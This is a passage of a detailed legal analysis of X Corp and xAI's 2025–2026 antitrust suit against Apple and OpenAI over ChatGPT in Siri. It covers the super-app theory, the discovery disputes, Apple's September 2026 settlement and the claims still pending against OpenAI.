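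Judge Pittman let the case continue in November 2025 without deciding these issues. He considered them better suited to summary judgment, according to MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025), and Apple settled before he ruled on them.

### From a weaker Grok to a dearer iPhone

Even if the plaintiffs had overcome the standing problem and the deal had made Grok noticeably worse, contrary to most of the evidence on prompts, they would still have had to show that a worse Grok made X a weaker super app. This is doubtful because the best-known super apps grew without generative AI. WeChat added payments in 2013 and mini programs in 2017, years before ChatGPT. KakaoTalk, Grab and Gojek also became popular by offering services such as messaging, taxis and payments.

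X had more basic problems that even a brilliant chatbot would not have fixed. When it sued, it had announced a payment service with Visa but not yet opened it to the public, and it needed licences from individual states to move money. Americans already had other apps for nearly everything it planned to offer. The plaintiffs could reply that AI might create a different kind of super app, in which people ask an assistant to book a flight instead of opening a mini program. That prediction is plausible, but X had not yet built such a product.

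9to5Mac added that the Asian super apps named in the complaint had succeeded under broadly similar App Store rules. It conceded that this doesn't prove the rules were harmless, since many social and economic conditions helped those apps. The objection is also stronger against the government's case than against this one, because Apple's deal with OpenAI did not exist when the Asian apps grew. Still, their success suggests that Apple was not the main reason the United States has no super app.

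The plaintiffs had better support for the idea that super apps make it easier to leave the iPhone. In *Apple's China Problem* (2017), the technology analyst Ben Thompson reported that only half of Chinese iPhone owners who bought a new phone in 2016 chose another iPhone, compared with more than 80% elsewhere. He attributed much of the difference to WeChat. Apple's board had evidently heard a similar explanation. But by late 2021, after American sanctions had crippled Huawei, Apple was the top smartphone seller in China, even though WeChat was as popular as ever. A super app may therefore make it easier to leave the iPhone without giving people a reason to leave.

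The link between super apps and iPhone prices looks weaker. If easier switching forced Apple to charge less, iPhones should be cheaper in China. In September 2024 the basic iPhone 16 went on sale there for 5,999 yuan, about $750 before sales tax, and in the United States for $799. The iPhone 16 Pro cost about $1,000 in both countries. The comparison is rough, because Apple may prefer to keep its prices similar around the world and China has strong local phone makers that America lacks. Still, it gives little reason to think a successful American super app would have cut iPhone prices by much.

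Even if every step were real, the final effect could be tiny. To take invented numbers, suppose 20 million American iPhone owners would use X as a super app, and a better Grok would have added another 10%, or 2 million people. If one in five of those 2 million relied on X enough to consider changing phones, and one in ten of that group switched, Apple would lose 40,000 customers. That is about 0.03% of 130 million American iPhone users, and Apple would hardly change its prices over it. A much better Grok might have had a much larger effect, but the plaintiffs would have needed an economist to estimate each number and defend it under cross-examination.

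Their best reply was that courts should not demand such precision when a threat is new, because by the time a super app is taking millions of customers from Apple, it is too late to protect that app's chance to compete. Christine Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, called the case a "canary in the coal mine" for later antitrust fights over AI, according to The Decoder's *xAI claims Apple and OpenAI are shutting out competitors by making exclusive*. She was describing the case's importance, not predicting that the plaintiffs would win. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical. She told Sullivan that xAI would have to show the partnership had "meaningfully raised prices for consumers, reduced innovation, or blocked consumer choice". On prices, the plaintiffs had a theory, set out in the five steps, but very little data. They had a better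 chance of showing reduced choice, but mainly in chatbots, which was a different claim.

### OpenAI as a threat to the iPhone

Nusca (2025), in *xAI sues Apple and OpenAI*, made the more basic objection that the complaint did not mention OpenAI threatened Apple as much as the plaintiffs did. If Apple feared that AI would make the iPhone unnecessary, it had little reason to help the most popular chatbot reach more people. ChatGPT already had far more users than Grok, and its app also works on Android. An iPhone owner who got used to ChatGPT through Siri, linked an account and built up a history of conversations could switch to a Samsung phone and keep using the same account and history.

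In May 2025, before X Corp and xAI sued, OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a hardware company co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion and make a new kind of device. That autumn, ChatGPT began to resemble the kind of super app that Apple was accused of suppressing, as OpenAI let people buy goods from Etsy sellers inside it and use other companies' services there, including Spotify and Booking.com.

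The plaintiffs could answer that Apple wanted to keep the threat under its own control. Inside Siri, Apple decided when to suggest ChatGPT, what data to send and how to display the answers. It may have preferred people to use a chatbot through Siri than through an independent app. This motive is coherent, but it doesn't explain why Apple would want only one partner. A company worried about depending on a chatbot maker would do better with several, so it could play them off against one another and drop any that became too powerful.

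The other answer is that Apple misjudged OpenAI. In June 2024 OpenAI had no announced hardware, while Apple was badly behind in AI and needed a chatbot quickly. Apple might have seen X as the greater danger and OpenAI as a useful supplier, and regretted it later. The Verge's *Apple’s OpenAI lawsuit is about who gets to define the post-smartphone era* treated Apple's later trade secrets suit against OpenAI as a fight over what comes after the phone. But Apple's urgent need for a chatbot was an ordinary reason to choose the best-known one, and Apple would have made the same choice if Musk had never thought of turning X into a super app.

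## How far the case went in court before September 2026

Judge Mark Pittman first asked why the case was in Fort Worth. X Corp has its headquarters in Bastrop, near Austin, and xAI, Apple and OpenAI have theirs in California. In October 2025, soon after Apple and OpenAI asked him to dismiss the suit, he ordered the parties to address that question quickly, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants Jurisdiction Briefing In Apple-ChatGPT Integration Antitrust Suit* (2025).

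### Why the case stayed in Fort Worth

Antitrust law lets a plaintiff sue a company in any federal district where it does business. Apple and OpenAI do business nearly everywhere, so the plaintiffs could file in Fort Worth. A judge can still transfer a case if another court would be clearly more convenient for the parties and witnesses, and most of the people who negotiated the ChatGPT deal presumably worked in California.

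X Corp and xAI urged Pittman to keep the case and stressed how fast his court was, according to Law360's running summary of the lawsuit, *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. On 16 October, he agreed. Brewer (2025) reported in *Fed. Judge Keeps X's Suit Against Apple, OpenAI In Texas* that he sarcastically advised the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth if they liked litigating there so much.

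Pittman noted that neither Apple nor OpenAI had moved to transfer the case, according to CoinCentral's *Judge Rebukes Forum-Shopping Claims, Retains X and xAI Case in Texas* (2025). He also had reason to be wary of transferring it on his own initiative. In 2024 he twice tried to send a lawsuit over credit card late fees to Washington, and the federal appeals court that reviews his rulings undid the transfer both times.

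Apple didn't ask to move the case out of Texas. One possible reason is that a transfer would probably have taken it to northern California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing Musk's own suit against OpenAI. She had also presided over Epic Games' antitrust case against Apple, and in April 2025 she had found Apple in contempt of court for evading her order to loosen its App Store rules. Another judge might have received the case, but the chance that she would get it gave Apple a reason to prefer Texas.

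Pittman also set a fast schedule. He put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning 19 October 2026 and required the parties to finish all discovery, including questioning of expert witnesses, by 22 May, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). The trial might have begun on any day in those four weeks, about 14 months after the complaint. The government's search case against Google took more than twice as long to reach trial.

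X Corp and xAI had asked for a fast schedule, but it had drawbacks for them. They had the burden of proof, and the schedule gave them seven months to get the evidence they needed, most of which was in the files of Apple, OpenAI and companies in Asia.

### The denial of the motions to dismiss

On 13 November Pittman denied both motions to dismiss in a brief order published by 9to5Mac. He wrote that the issues were better suited to summary judgment, and that his order "should not be construed as a judgment (or pre-judgment) on the merits". He would consider factual disputes later, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. Bloomberg Law reported that he also told both sides to explain their positions in further filings.

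Formally, the order meant that all ten claims were valid if the alleged facts were true, even the two about Apple's alleged smartphone monopoly, which relied on the longest chain of reasoning. Judges often dismiss the weaker claims in a complaint of this size and explain why the others survive, but Pittman let all ten proceed without explaining why.

The judge may have thought all ten claims plausible, or he may have thought it a waste of time to write a long opinion on allegations when he would have evidence within a year. His remark about summary judgment fits the second explanation better, and Law360 took it as a suggestion that he might resolve the suit without a jury trial. Because the order gave no reasons, it is a poor guide to how he would have ruled later, and it gives other courts no reasoning to follow.

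After the denial, Apple could not appeal immediately without special permission, had to keep handing over documents, and faced the expense and publicity of a full case. But it kept all its legal arguments, and could have argued again at summary judgment that the OpenAI agreement was not exclusive and that xAI was the wrong company to bring claims over smartphones.

The plaintiffs would have had a harder task at that stage, because they would have needed a contract term, an email or testimony showing that Apple had agreed to keep other chatbots out of Siri. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), a plaintiff who relies on ambiguous evidence of an unlawful agreement must also offer evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Apple's refusals to integrate Grok would not have met that test by themselves.

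Apple also had to file a formal answer admitting or denying each numbered allegation and listing its defences. 9to5Mac's *Here's the latest on xAI's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI* reports that Pittman gave Apple and OpenAI a routine extension until 11 December. No press account appears to describe what Apple filed. The answer would be worth reading because Apple would have had to address specific points about the contract, such as whether it barred other chatbots, rather than choose which arguments to make.

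### Source code and a former researcher

The parties fought over discovery from the start. Pittman referred disputes to Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's rulings on such matters only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law. By 22 January 2026, less than five months into the case, the docket had more than 135 entries and was, Ray wrote, "replete with countless discovery disputes".

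Musk's side was also suing OpenAI in California, where documents from the Texas case might have been useful. In December 2025, X Corp, Apple and OpenAI agreed to take any future dispute over such use to a federal judge in Texas, according to Brewer (2025), in *X Corp., Apple, OpenAI Hash Out Antitrust Suit Discovery*. The agreement left open whether the documents could be used in California. It still gave Apple useful protection, since its confidential papers might otherwise have surfaced in the case between Musk and OpenAI.

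On 22 January, Ray refused access to ChatGPT's source code because the request was disproportionate as well as irrelevant. Federal rules limit discovery to relevant material whose likely benefit justifies the burden of producing it. Ray held that a company seeking something as sensitive as a competitor's source code must first show that it has tried to get the information another way, which X Corp and xAI had not done. He said they were offering OpenAI a choice between handing over its most sensitive property and admitting that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone.

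The plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who had led its work on AI alignment before leaving for Anthropic in May 2024. OpenAI objected that Leike had worked on a separate project. The court refused the request in early February, finding that his documents would be relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all" (quoted in 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*). Leike resigned the month before Apple announced the ChatGPT integration, so he seems unlikely to have known much about it.

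### The accusation that xAI destroyed evidence

On 2 February 2026, during discovery, OpenAI accused xAI before the court of systematically destroying evidence. It said xAI had staff communicate through Signal and X's own XChat, messaging apps that can delete messages automatically.

OpenAI's main evidence was a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the company's default way to communicate internally. He had discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, he said, and Musk had set the messages to delete within a week. He said executives used shorter settings for more sensitive subjects. The topics included how Grok was performing against ChatGPT and other competitors. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in another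 case.

The accusation was important because of what the messages were about. If xAI executives told each other in the spring of 2025 that Grok was doing well, or that a lack of computing power was holding it back, those messages would have undermined the claim that the iPhone deal was depriving it of prompts. Complaints about the deal would have helped xAI.

OpenAI had asked the plaintiffs to admit that executives had used apps that automatically delete messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. The plaintiffs denied this on the basis that they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI argued that nobody could be currently aware of a message that had been automatically deleted. It also said that almost three months after its first requests, the plaintiffs had produced only a handful of corporate policies from their private files.

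To win severe penalties, OpenAI would have had to show that xAI had a duty to keep the messages and deleted them to deprive an opponent of them. The duty begins when a company should expect a lawsuit. OpenAI dated it to Musk's posts of 10 June 2024, but that date is hard to support because he threatened that day to ban Apple devices from his companies, not to sue. The witness could not say what happened after he left xAI on 25 July 2025, more than two weeks before Musk publicly threatened Apple with legal action. OpenAI argued more convincingly that companies do not decide overnight to bring a 61-page antitrust complaint, and that the existing litigation required xAI to keep messages about OpenAI anyway.

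The witness was also working for OpenAI when he signed the statement, so he had a reason to favour it. But he was testifying under oath about events he had taken part in, and Musk had publicly praised XChat's "vanishing messages". In 2022 a Delaware court hearing Twitter's suit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company had found it likely that people on Musk's side had let Signal messages delete automatically.

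OpenAI asked Ray and Pittman for several remedies:

- an order that the plaintiffs stop using disappearing messages for business and certify that they had stopped
- a ruling that treated the plaintiffs' evasive answers as admissions
- an investigation by a neutral forensic expert, with a court-appointed official to settle disputes about it
- the chance to seek further penalties once the facts were known, which could include telling the jury to assume the lost messages were unfavourable to xAI, or dismissing the case.

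9to5Mac reported that week that the court had not yet ruled, and later coverage mentions no decision. MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026) recounted the history of the case in June and mentioned the accusation but no outcome. The court evidently did not impose the harshest penalty, since the plaintiffs were still pursuing their claims in September. An instruction to the jury would have helped Apple as well as OpenAI, because the jury would have decided the claims against both.

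Each side accused the other of hiding documents. In April, X Corp asked the court to make OpenAI hand over several sets of documents, saying OpenAI had "persistently evaded" earlier requests, according to Law360. Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, were due to begin that month, and lawyers want the documents first so they can ask about them. Press coverage does not report how the court ruled on this motion either.

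### Tim Cook and Apple's files

In the spring, X Corp wanted to question Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and another senior executive. Apple asked the court for a protective order to prevent both depositions, according to *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal* (Jarvis, 2026).

Requests to depose a chief executive are common, because almost any dispute with a large company can be traced to a decision its chief executive approved. A plaintiff can use the threat of a deposition to apply pressure, and chief executives often know less about the details than their staff. Courts therefore tend to ask whether the executive has personal knowledge that nobody else can supply. In *Salter v. Upjohn* (1979), the appeals court that covers Texas upheld an order requiring a plaintiff to question other employees before deposing the company's president.

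X Corp had a reasonable basis for seeking evidence from Cook. Sundar Pichai of Google had testified that he discussed Gemini with Cook personally in 2024. If Cook told Pichai why Apple was starting with ChatGPT alone, they may have been the only two people who heard the explanation, and Pichai's company was not a party to the case.

No ruling on the depositions has been reported. On 13 May, however, Ray decided a related dispute about whose files Apple had to search, along with several other requests. 9to5Mac's *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit* gives the results:

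| Request | Made by | Ray's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search Tim Cook's files | X Corp and xAI | Refused |
| Search the files of Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief | X Corp and xAI | Granted, with documents due by 17 June |
| Search the files of an Apple employee who knew about iPhone sales | X Corp and xAI | Refused |
| Produce documents about Apple's partnership with Google | X Corp and xAI | Granted in part, with documents due by 17 June |
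| Produce documents on how Apple's own staff use AI | X Corp and xAI | Refused |
| Search Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails and his other text and XChat accounts | OpenAI | Granted, with documents due by 3 June |

Apple had to search Federighi's files and hand over what was relevant. He did not become a defendant, though the headline about adding him "to" the lawsuit could suggest that he did.

The plaintiffs had argued that Cook and Federighi both made "high-level, strategic decisions" about the OpenAI agreement. Ray accepted that Federighi might have evidence that Apple had not already produced, since Federighi was probably a key decision maker on Apple's software. But he found that the plaintiffs had not explained what Cook's files would add to Federighi's. *Judge Says X Can't Make Tim Cook Custodian In ChatGPT Suit* (Brewer, 2026) led with the refusal to include Cook, but Federighi's files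 probably mattered more to the plaintiffs. Federighi ran the teams that built the integration, and he said in June 2024 that Apple might add Gemini. His emails could have shown whether Apple actually planned to add other chatbots.

The ruling on Cook's files didn't settle whether the plaintiffs could question him. But it would have made a deposition harder to obtain, because they had failed to persuade Ray that Cook had any unique evidence. They might have tried again if Federighi's files pointed to conversations that only Cook could explain.

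#### The Google documents

Ray's decision on the Google partnership concerned the central issue in the case. The plaintiffs had asked for documents about the partnership generally. Ray thought this request too broad, but ordered Apple to produce the documents that "refer to potential exclusivity clauses" concerning the company that supplies AI for Apple's products.

In its talks with Google, Apple might have described the limits of its OpenAI contract, which it had few other occasions to discuss with outsiders. If Google had asked for a Gemini option in Siri and Apple had replied that it could not offer one until 2027, that email would have been strong evidence of exclusivity, whatever the OpenAI contract said. A reply that Apple was free to add Gemini at any time would have been nearly as strong evidence in Apple's favour, because Apple would have had no reason to mislead Google about it.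 The documents were due almost three months before the settlement, so the plaintiffs had probably read them by then, but none has become public.

#### The iPhone sales documents

The request about iPhone sales mattered most for claims 2 and 3, the smartphone monopoly claims. Ray refused it because documents about competition in the smartphone industry "writ large" went far beyond the scope of the case.

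This is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in which X Corp and xAI accused Apple of monopolising smartphones. Apple's own records of prices, sales and customers who left for other phones would have been the best evidence on that question. Ray may have meant only that this request was too broad, or that Apple had already supplied enough. The plaintiffs could still have used research firms' estimates of how many phones each company sells, but those do not show whether customers leave when Apple raises its prices. If Ray's view of the scope had held, it would have hurt the claims about smartphones much more than the claim about the OpenAI agreement.

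His refusal of the documents about Apple's internal use of AI did little damage to the plaintiffs' case, because the tools employees use for work have little to do with what Apple agreed with OpenAI. The plaintiffs may have hoped to show which chatbots Apple's staff preferred, and a preference for Grok would have embarrassed Apple.

### Musk's emails

X Corp and xAI fought the part of the May ruling that concerned Musk. Their lawyers said they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and that their clients did not control those companies' emails. SpaceX had bought xAI by then, but a subsidiary does not ordinarily control its parent's files.

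OpenAI answered that Musk ran all these companies and used the accounts interchangeably. As evidence, it offered an internal document in which xAI's finance chief wrote to him at his SpaceX address about xAI business. Ray found this persuasive. X Corp and xAI filed objections with Pittman at the start of June and asked him to pause the order, and he rejected both requests the next day, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*.

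Pittman wrote that the emails to the SpaceX address were "sufficient to compel discovery" by themselves. He reasoned that a company has the right to obtain its chief executive's emails about its business, even from someone else's account. Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026) gave the same ground for the decision. Pittman set no new deadline, although the original one was about a day away and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told Ray in May that they didn't know how long the search would take.

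The emails could also have mattered to Apple, because they might have shown what Musk thought was holding Grok back, or whether he saw the suit mainly as a way to get better treatment in the App Store. If xAI's executives did conduct most of their business in auto-deleting messages, emails would have been among the few records left.

Apple and OpenAI also wanted to question X Corp employees. On 26 May, they told the court that X Corp was refusing to schedule as many depositions as it was required to, according to *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions* (Brewer, 2026). That was four days after the original discovery deadline. The result of this dispute is also unreported.

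### Requests to super app companies abroad

The plaintiffs had the least success outside the United States. Their theory that Apple was protecting the iPhone from super apps depended on experience in Asia, so they asked Pittman to seek documents from the companies that run those apps. He approved the requests, which went abroad under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty that lets a court in one country ask another country to collect evidence for it.

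Besides App Store rankings, the requests to Kakao and Alipay covered much of what the plaintiffs needed. The plaintiffs asked how super apps affect people's ability to change phones, how Apple's rules had affected the companies' apps, and whether and why the companies planned to add generative AI, according to 9to5Mac. Answers to the last question could have supported the weak link between a better chatbot and a better super app.

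Kakao's answer might not have helped the plaintiffs, however. Kakao had recently made a deal with OpenAI to put ChatGPT in its super app, KakaoTalk. That deal would have suggested that super apps benefit from chatbots, but also that they can get them from other companies. X would then not have needed Grok to be good, and the iPhone deal would have done less to hold X back.

South Korea refused the Kakao request in January 2026 because it was disproportionate and too broad. Singapore later refused four more, concerning Gojek, Grab, GrabTaxi and WeChat. The refusal became public around 1 June, when MacTech's *Singapore says nope to xAI's requests for documents from local companies* (2026) covered it. It came from the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office, which gave three reasons according to 9to5Mac's *Singapore court denies xAI's requests for documents in lawsuit*:

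1. It considered antitrust and unfair competition claims to be outside the treaty, which covers civil and commercial cases.
2. The requests did not identify the companies precisely enough. The names given for Gojek and Grab did not match any entry in Singapore's business register.
3. The plaintiffs had asked for whole categories of documents, on subjects such as revenue, app usage and customers' switching behaviour, instead of particular documents.

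Wrong company names are easy to correct, but the objection to broad categories reflects a more fundamental difference between legal systems. American discovery lets a party request all documents on a subject without knowing what they contain. Many other countries expect a party to know which document it wants, and the treaty lets them refuse anything broader. Singapore called the requests a "fishing expedition".

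Requests concerning companies in China, Indonesia, Japan, India and Vietnam were still pending in early June, and none is reported to have succeeded. The plaintiffs could still have called an economist to testify about super apps on the basis of published data, and they had Apple's remarks about the threat, taken from the Justice Department's suit. But they had apparently obtained nothing from the companies best placed to know whether super apps make people more willing to give up an iPhone.

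### The position on 13 September 2026

The day before news of the settlement, Apple still faced the same eight claims as a year earlier. No judge had ruled on whether its agreement with OpenAI was exclusive, how to define the two markets, or whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue over smartphones.

The rest of the timetable is less certain because press reports describe only the October 2025 schedule, which would have put the start of the trial docket five weeks away. That schedule was already slipping by the spring. Discovery was supposed to end on 22 May, but Ray set June due dates for documents, so either Pittman had extended the deadline or the court was making exceptions to it.

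The delay would have especially hampered expert witnesses. Each side would have needed economists to define the markets and estimate the harm, and the plaintiffs' economists would have wanted to see Federighi's files and the Google documents first. Press coverage from before the settlement mentions no expert reports, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because parties exchange them privately and often file them under seal.

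It does not mention a summary judgment motion either. The court's local rules bar such motions in the last 90 days before trial unless the judge allows them. With a trial docket starting on 19 October, the cut-off would have been about 21 July. OpenAI's request for a ruling before trial came to light only on 23 September, so either OpenAI had filed it at least two months earlier and the papers emerged late, or Pittman had changed the schedule or waived the rule. A public copy of the case docket would show which of these happened.

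It is not known whether Apple had filed a similar motion, but it had good reason to prepare one because Pittman had effectively invited it in November. Constantin reported that the plaintiffs asked Pittman on 14 September to dismiss their claims against Apple.

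## The settlement and the dismissal of the claims against Apple

On 14 September 2026, X Corp and xAI told the court in Fort Worth that they had "resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc." They asked Judge Pittman to dismiss those claims with prejudice, meaning they could not bring them again. Apple did not oppose the request, and Pittman granted it the same day, Katz reported. The case against Apple had lasted almost 13 months.

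*Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the filing gave no reasons and did not say whether the companies had settled. "Resolved" could have meant that the plaintiffs had dropped their claims without an agreement. By the end of the week it was clear that a written agreement existed, because Pittman had read it.

### OpenAI's attempt to see the agreement

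OpenAI, still a defendant, said it did not know what Apple had agreed to. It was already seeking the terms on Monday, according to Katz. On Tuesday 15 September it filed an emergency motion arguing that the terms might undermine the allegations it still faced, Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported.

Pittman ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of the agreement for in-camera review, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. This meant he would read it privately to decide whether OpenAI could see it. He must have made the order on Tuesday or Wednesday, because AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) covered it on Wednesday 16 September. Pittman had already granted the dismissal, although the AppleInsider headline suggests it was still in doubt.

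Pittman ruled against OpenAI on Thursday 17 September, according to DoNews' *美法官驳回OpenAI动议，苹果无需公开与SpaceXAI和解协议* (2026), a Chinese news item. Its publisher says an AI model wrote it, but the timestamp supports the date. The item appeared at 10:50 on 18 September in Beijing, which was 21:50 on 17 September in Fort Worth, so Pittman had ruled by then.

MacDailyNews' *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple’s confidential settlement* (2026) reports two grounds for the ruling. Pittman found that the agreement contained no "information relevant to the issues to be decided at summary judgment or trial". He also stressed that courts have long preferred to keep settlements confidential because parties are more willing to settle if the terms stay private.

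The finding on relevance was probably decisive, because discovery covers only relevant material, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) had noted in a May order in the same case. Confidentiality alone does not usually block a request for relevant material, since a judge can let a party's outside lawyers read a document but bar them from sharing it with the party.

Private review put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its lawyers could not argue about wording they had never seen, and they knew better than the judge which details might help their defence. But Pittman had been handling the case for a year, and the alternative was to show OpenAI the agreement before deciding whether it was entitled to see it.

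### What the agreement might contain

Neither Apple nor Musk's companies have publicly explained why they settled. They did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the day of the filing, and Constantin wrote that nobody had disclosed the terms.

Apple was fighting OpenAI in another court at the time, over the alleged theft of hardware secrets. Apple had asked for an order stopping OpenAI from using any such secrets, and OpenAI responded on 31 August, two weeks before the settlement, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Apple and Musk therefore had a common opponent, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the settlement.

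Judging from Pittman's ruling, the agreement probably contains no statement by Apple about whether its deal with OpenAI was exclusive, and no promise by Apple to help the plaintiffs at trial. Such a statement would have been relevant to the main dispute in the case. A promise to help would have been relevant because OpenAI could have used it to question the reliability of Apple's witnesses.

A promise to put Grok in Siri is harder to rule out. It could have affected the plaintiffs' request for an injunction, but Pittman might have thought that Apple's future use of Grok was weak evidence of what it agreed with OpenAI in 2024. The federal rules of evidence also prevent parties from using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, though they allow it for other purposes, such as showing a witness's bias.

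The ruling gives almost no indication of whether Apple paid to settle, or how much. A payment from Apple could reduce what OpenAI owes, but the court would need to know the amount only after a verdict against OpenAI. Pittman could therefore have found the agreement irrelevant to "summary judgment or trial" whether Apple paid a large sum or nothing.

### Why the plaintiffs needed the judge's permission

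Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives plaintiffs three ways to drop a case voluntarily:

- Before the defendant has answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment, the plaintiff can simply file a notice.
- Later, the plaintiff can file an agreement signed by every party that has appeared in the case.
- Otherwise, the plaintiff must ask the judge, who can attach conditions.

Apple's deadline to answer the complaint had been 11 December 2025, so it was almost certainly too late for X Corp and xAI to dismiss the claims by notice. A signed agreement to dismiss them would have needed OpenAI's signature as well as Apple's, and OpenAI could have withheld its signature until it saw the terms. X Corp and xAI avoided that problem by asking the judge to dismiss the claims.

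In *Plains Growers v. Ickes-Braun Glasshouses* (1973), the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that a plaintiff can use the rule to drop one defendant and continue against another. The plaintiff can do so even though the rule refers to dismissing "an action", which could mean the whole lawsuit.

Courts usually grant these requests unless the dismissal would cause another party legal harm, such as the loss of a defence. Having to defend the case alone does not normally count as legal harm. This helps explain how Pittman could grant the request within a day, before OpenAI had filed its emergency motion.

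Pittman approved the dismissal, but his approval did not cover the terms of the settlement. Judges must examine the terms in some kinds of case, including class actions, where the settlement binds people who did not negotiate it, but they generally do not when companies settle a private dispute. Pittman apparently had not seen the agreement when he dismissed the claims, since he ordered the companies to give him a copy only after OpenAI complained.

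### What the dismissal prevents

A dismissal with prejudice has much the same effect on future lawsuits as a judgment for the defendant. X Corp and xAI cannot sue Apple again over the ChatGPT integration as it stood, the App Store rankings they complained about, or the alleged smartphone monopoly. They also cannot sue over the same facts under a different law, such as a California statute on unfair competition, if they could have included that claim in this suit. SpaceX, which owns both companies, probably could not bring the claims for them either, because courts generally hold a parent company to the result of a lawsuit it controls.

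The dismissal does not protect Apple from claims about its later conduct. In *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955), a company that rented out film posters had sued a larger supplier for monopolisation, settled, and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice. It sued again six years later, alleging that the supplier had continued its old conduct and added to it. The Supreme Court allowed the second suit because the earlier dismissal could not extinguish claims that did not yet exist.

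For example, if Apple opened Siri to several chatbots in 2027 and signed a new agreement that excluded Grok, xAI could probably sue over that agreement. It would have a much harder time suing only over continuing harm from the 2024 deal. The settlement may also contain a broader promise not to sue, although courts generally refuse to enforce advance permission to break antitrust law.

In *Lawlor*, the Supreme Court also noted that the first case had ended without any findings, so the dismissal had not decided any of the disputed facts. Likewise, neither OpenAI nor the plaintiffs, X Corp and xAI, can cite the settlement or the dismissal of the claims against Apple as proof of whether OpenAI's agreement with Apple was lawful.

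MacDailyNews, an Apple news blog, wrote that Apple was out of the case "free and clear". That is true of this lawsuit, but the government was not a party to the settlement, so the Justice Department's suit against Apple, which also includes allegations about super apps, is unaffected.

### The claims OpenAI still faces

Claims 2 and 3, the two against Apple alone, have ended. The other eight continue against OpenAI. Claim 1 concerns OpenAI's agreement with Apple, claims 4 and 5 concern its alleged chatbot monopoly, claims 6 and 7 concern the alleged conspiracies with Apple, and claims 8 to 10 are under Texas law.

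Claim 6 now looks especially odd because OpenAI still has to defend itself against the accusation that it conspired to protect Apple's smartphone monopoly, while Apple no longer has to answer it. To win on this claim, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI specifically intended Apple to have that monopoly. OpenAI gained from reaching more iPhone users, but it had no obvious interest in people having fewer other phones to choose from, since they could use ChatGPT on those too. By May 2025, OpenAI was also planning its own hardware.

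The App Store allegations lost most of their importance when Apple left the case. Apple ran the store, chose the Must-Have Apps and reviewed Grok's updates. Those decisions count against OpenAI only if it asked for them or agreed to them.

The settlement also limits what an injunction could achieve. Pittman could still forbid OpenAI from enforcing any exclusivity term in its contract with Apple or signing another. But Apple is no longer a defendant, so he could not simply order it to build Grok into Siri. xAI would need Apple's consent for that, unless the settlement already includes it.

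### Proving an agreement without Apple

A plaintiff does not have to sue every member of an alleged conspiracy. The Supreme Court applied the general principle in *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), in which a patient sued the maker of a device that broke in his back. The Court held that he did not have to sue his doctor and hospital in the same case, even though they might share the blame. X Corp and xAI can therefore ask a jury to find that Apple and OpenAI conspired. Such a verdict would not bind Apple, because Apple would have had no chance to defend itself at trial.

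Settling with Apple does not automatically release OpenAI. Under an old common-law rule, releasing one wrongdoer released everyone who had taken part. The Supreme Court rejected that rule for antitrust cases in *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1971), where Hazeltine argued that Zenith's earlier settlement with other alleged conspirators also protected Hazeltine. The Court held that a settlement releases only those the parties intend to release, and X Corp and xAI expressly said they would continue against OpenAI.

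Apple's absence from the case makes some evidence harder to use against OpenAI. Suppose an Apple manager told a colleague in a 2024 email that Apple had promised OpenAI to keep Gemini out of Siri. If Apple were still a defendant, the plaintiffs could use the email against it as its own employee's statement. OpenAI can object that the email is hearsay, an out-of-court statement by someone who does not work for OpenAI. The plaintiffs could overcome that objection by showing that the manager wrote the email to further a conspiracy between the two companies. But the judge would first have to find it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed, and the email alone could not establish that.

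The contract itself does not have this problem, because it is the parties' agreement rather than someone's description of it. Either side can also play the jury a recorded deposition if the witness lives more than 100 miles from the courthouse. This matters because most of Apple's relevant staff work in California, too far away for the court in Fort Worth to compel them to attend. The depositions the plaintiffs took before the settlement are therefore more valuable, and the plaintiffs would be worse off if they never got to question Tim Cook.

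Apple's dismissal may hurt OpenAI more than it hurts the plaintiffs. Apple was in the best position to explain why it had rejected other chatbots. OpenAI can still tell the jury that Apple made the choice alone, but it now has to prove this mostly with documents and witnesses from Apple, which is suing OpenAI in a separate case. Apple still has good reason to maintain that the deal was not exclusive, because changing its account would help the Justice Department and contradict what its lawyers told Pittman.

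### What OpenAI might have to pay

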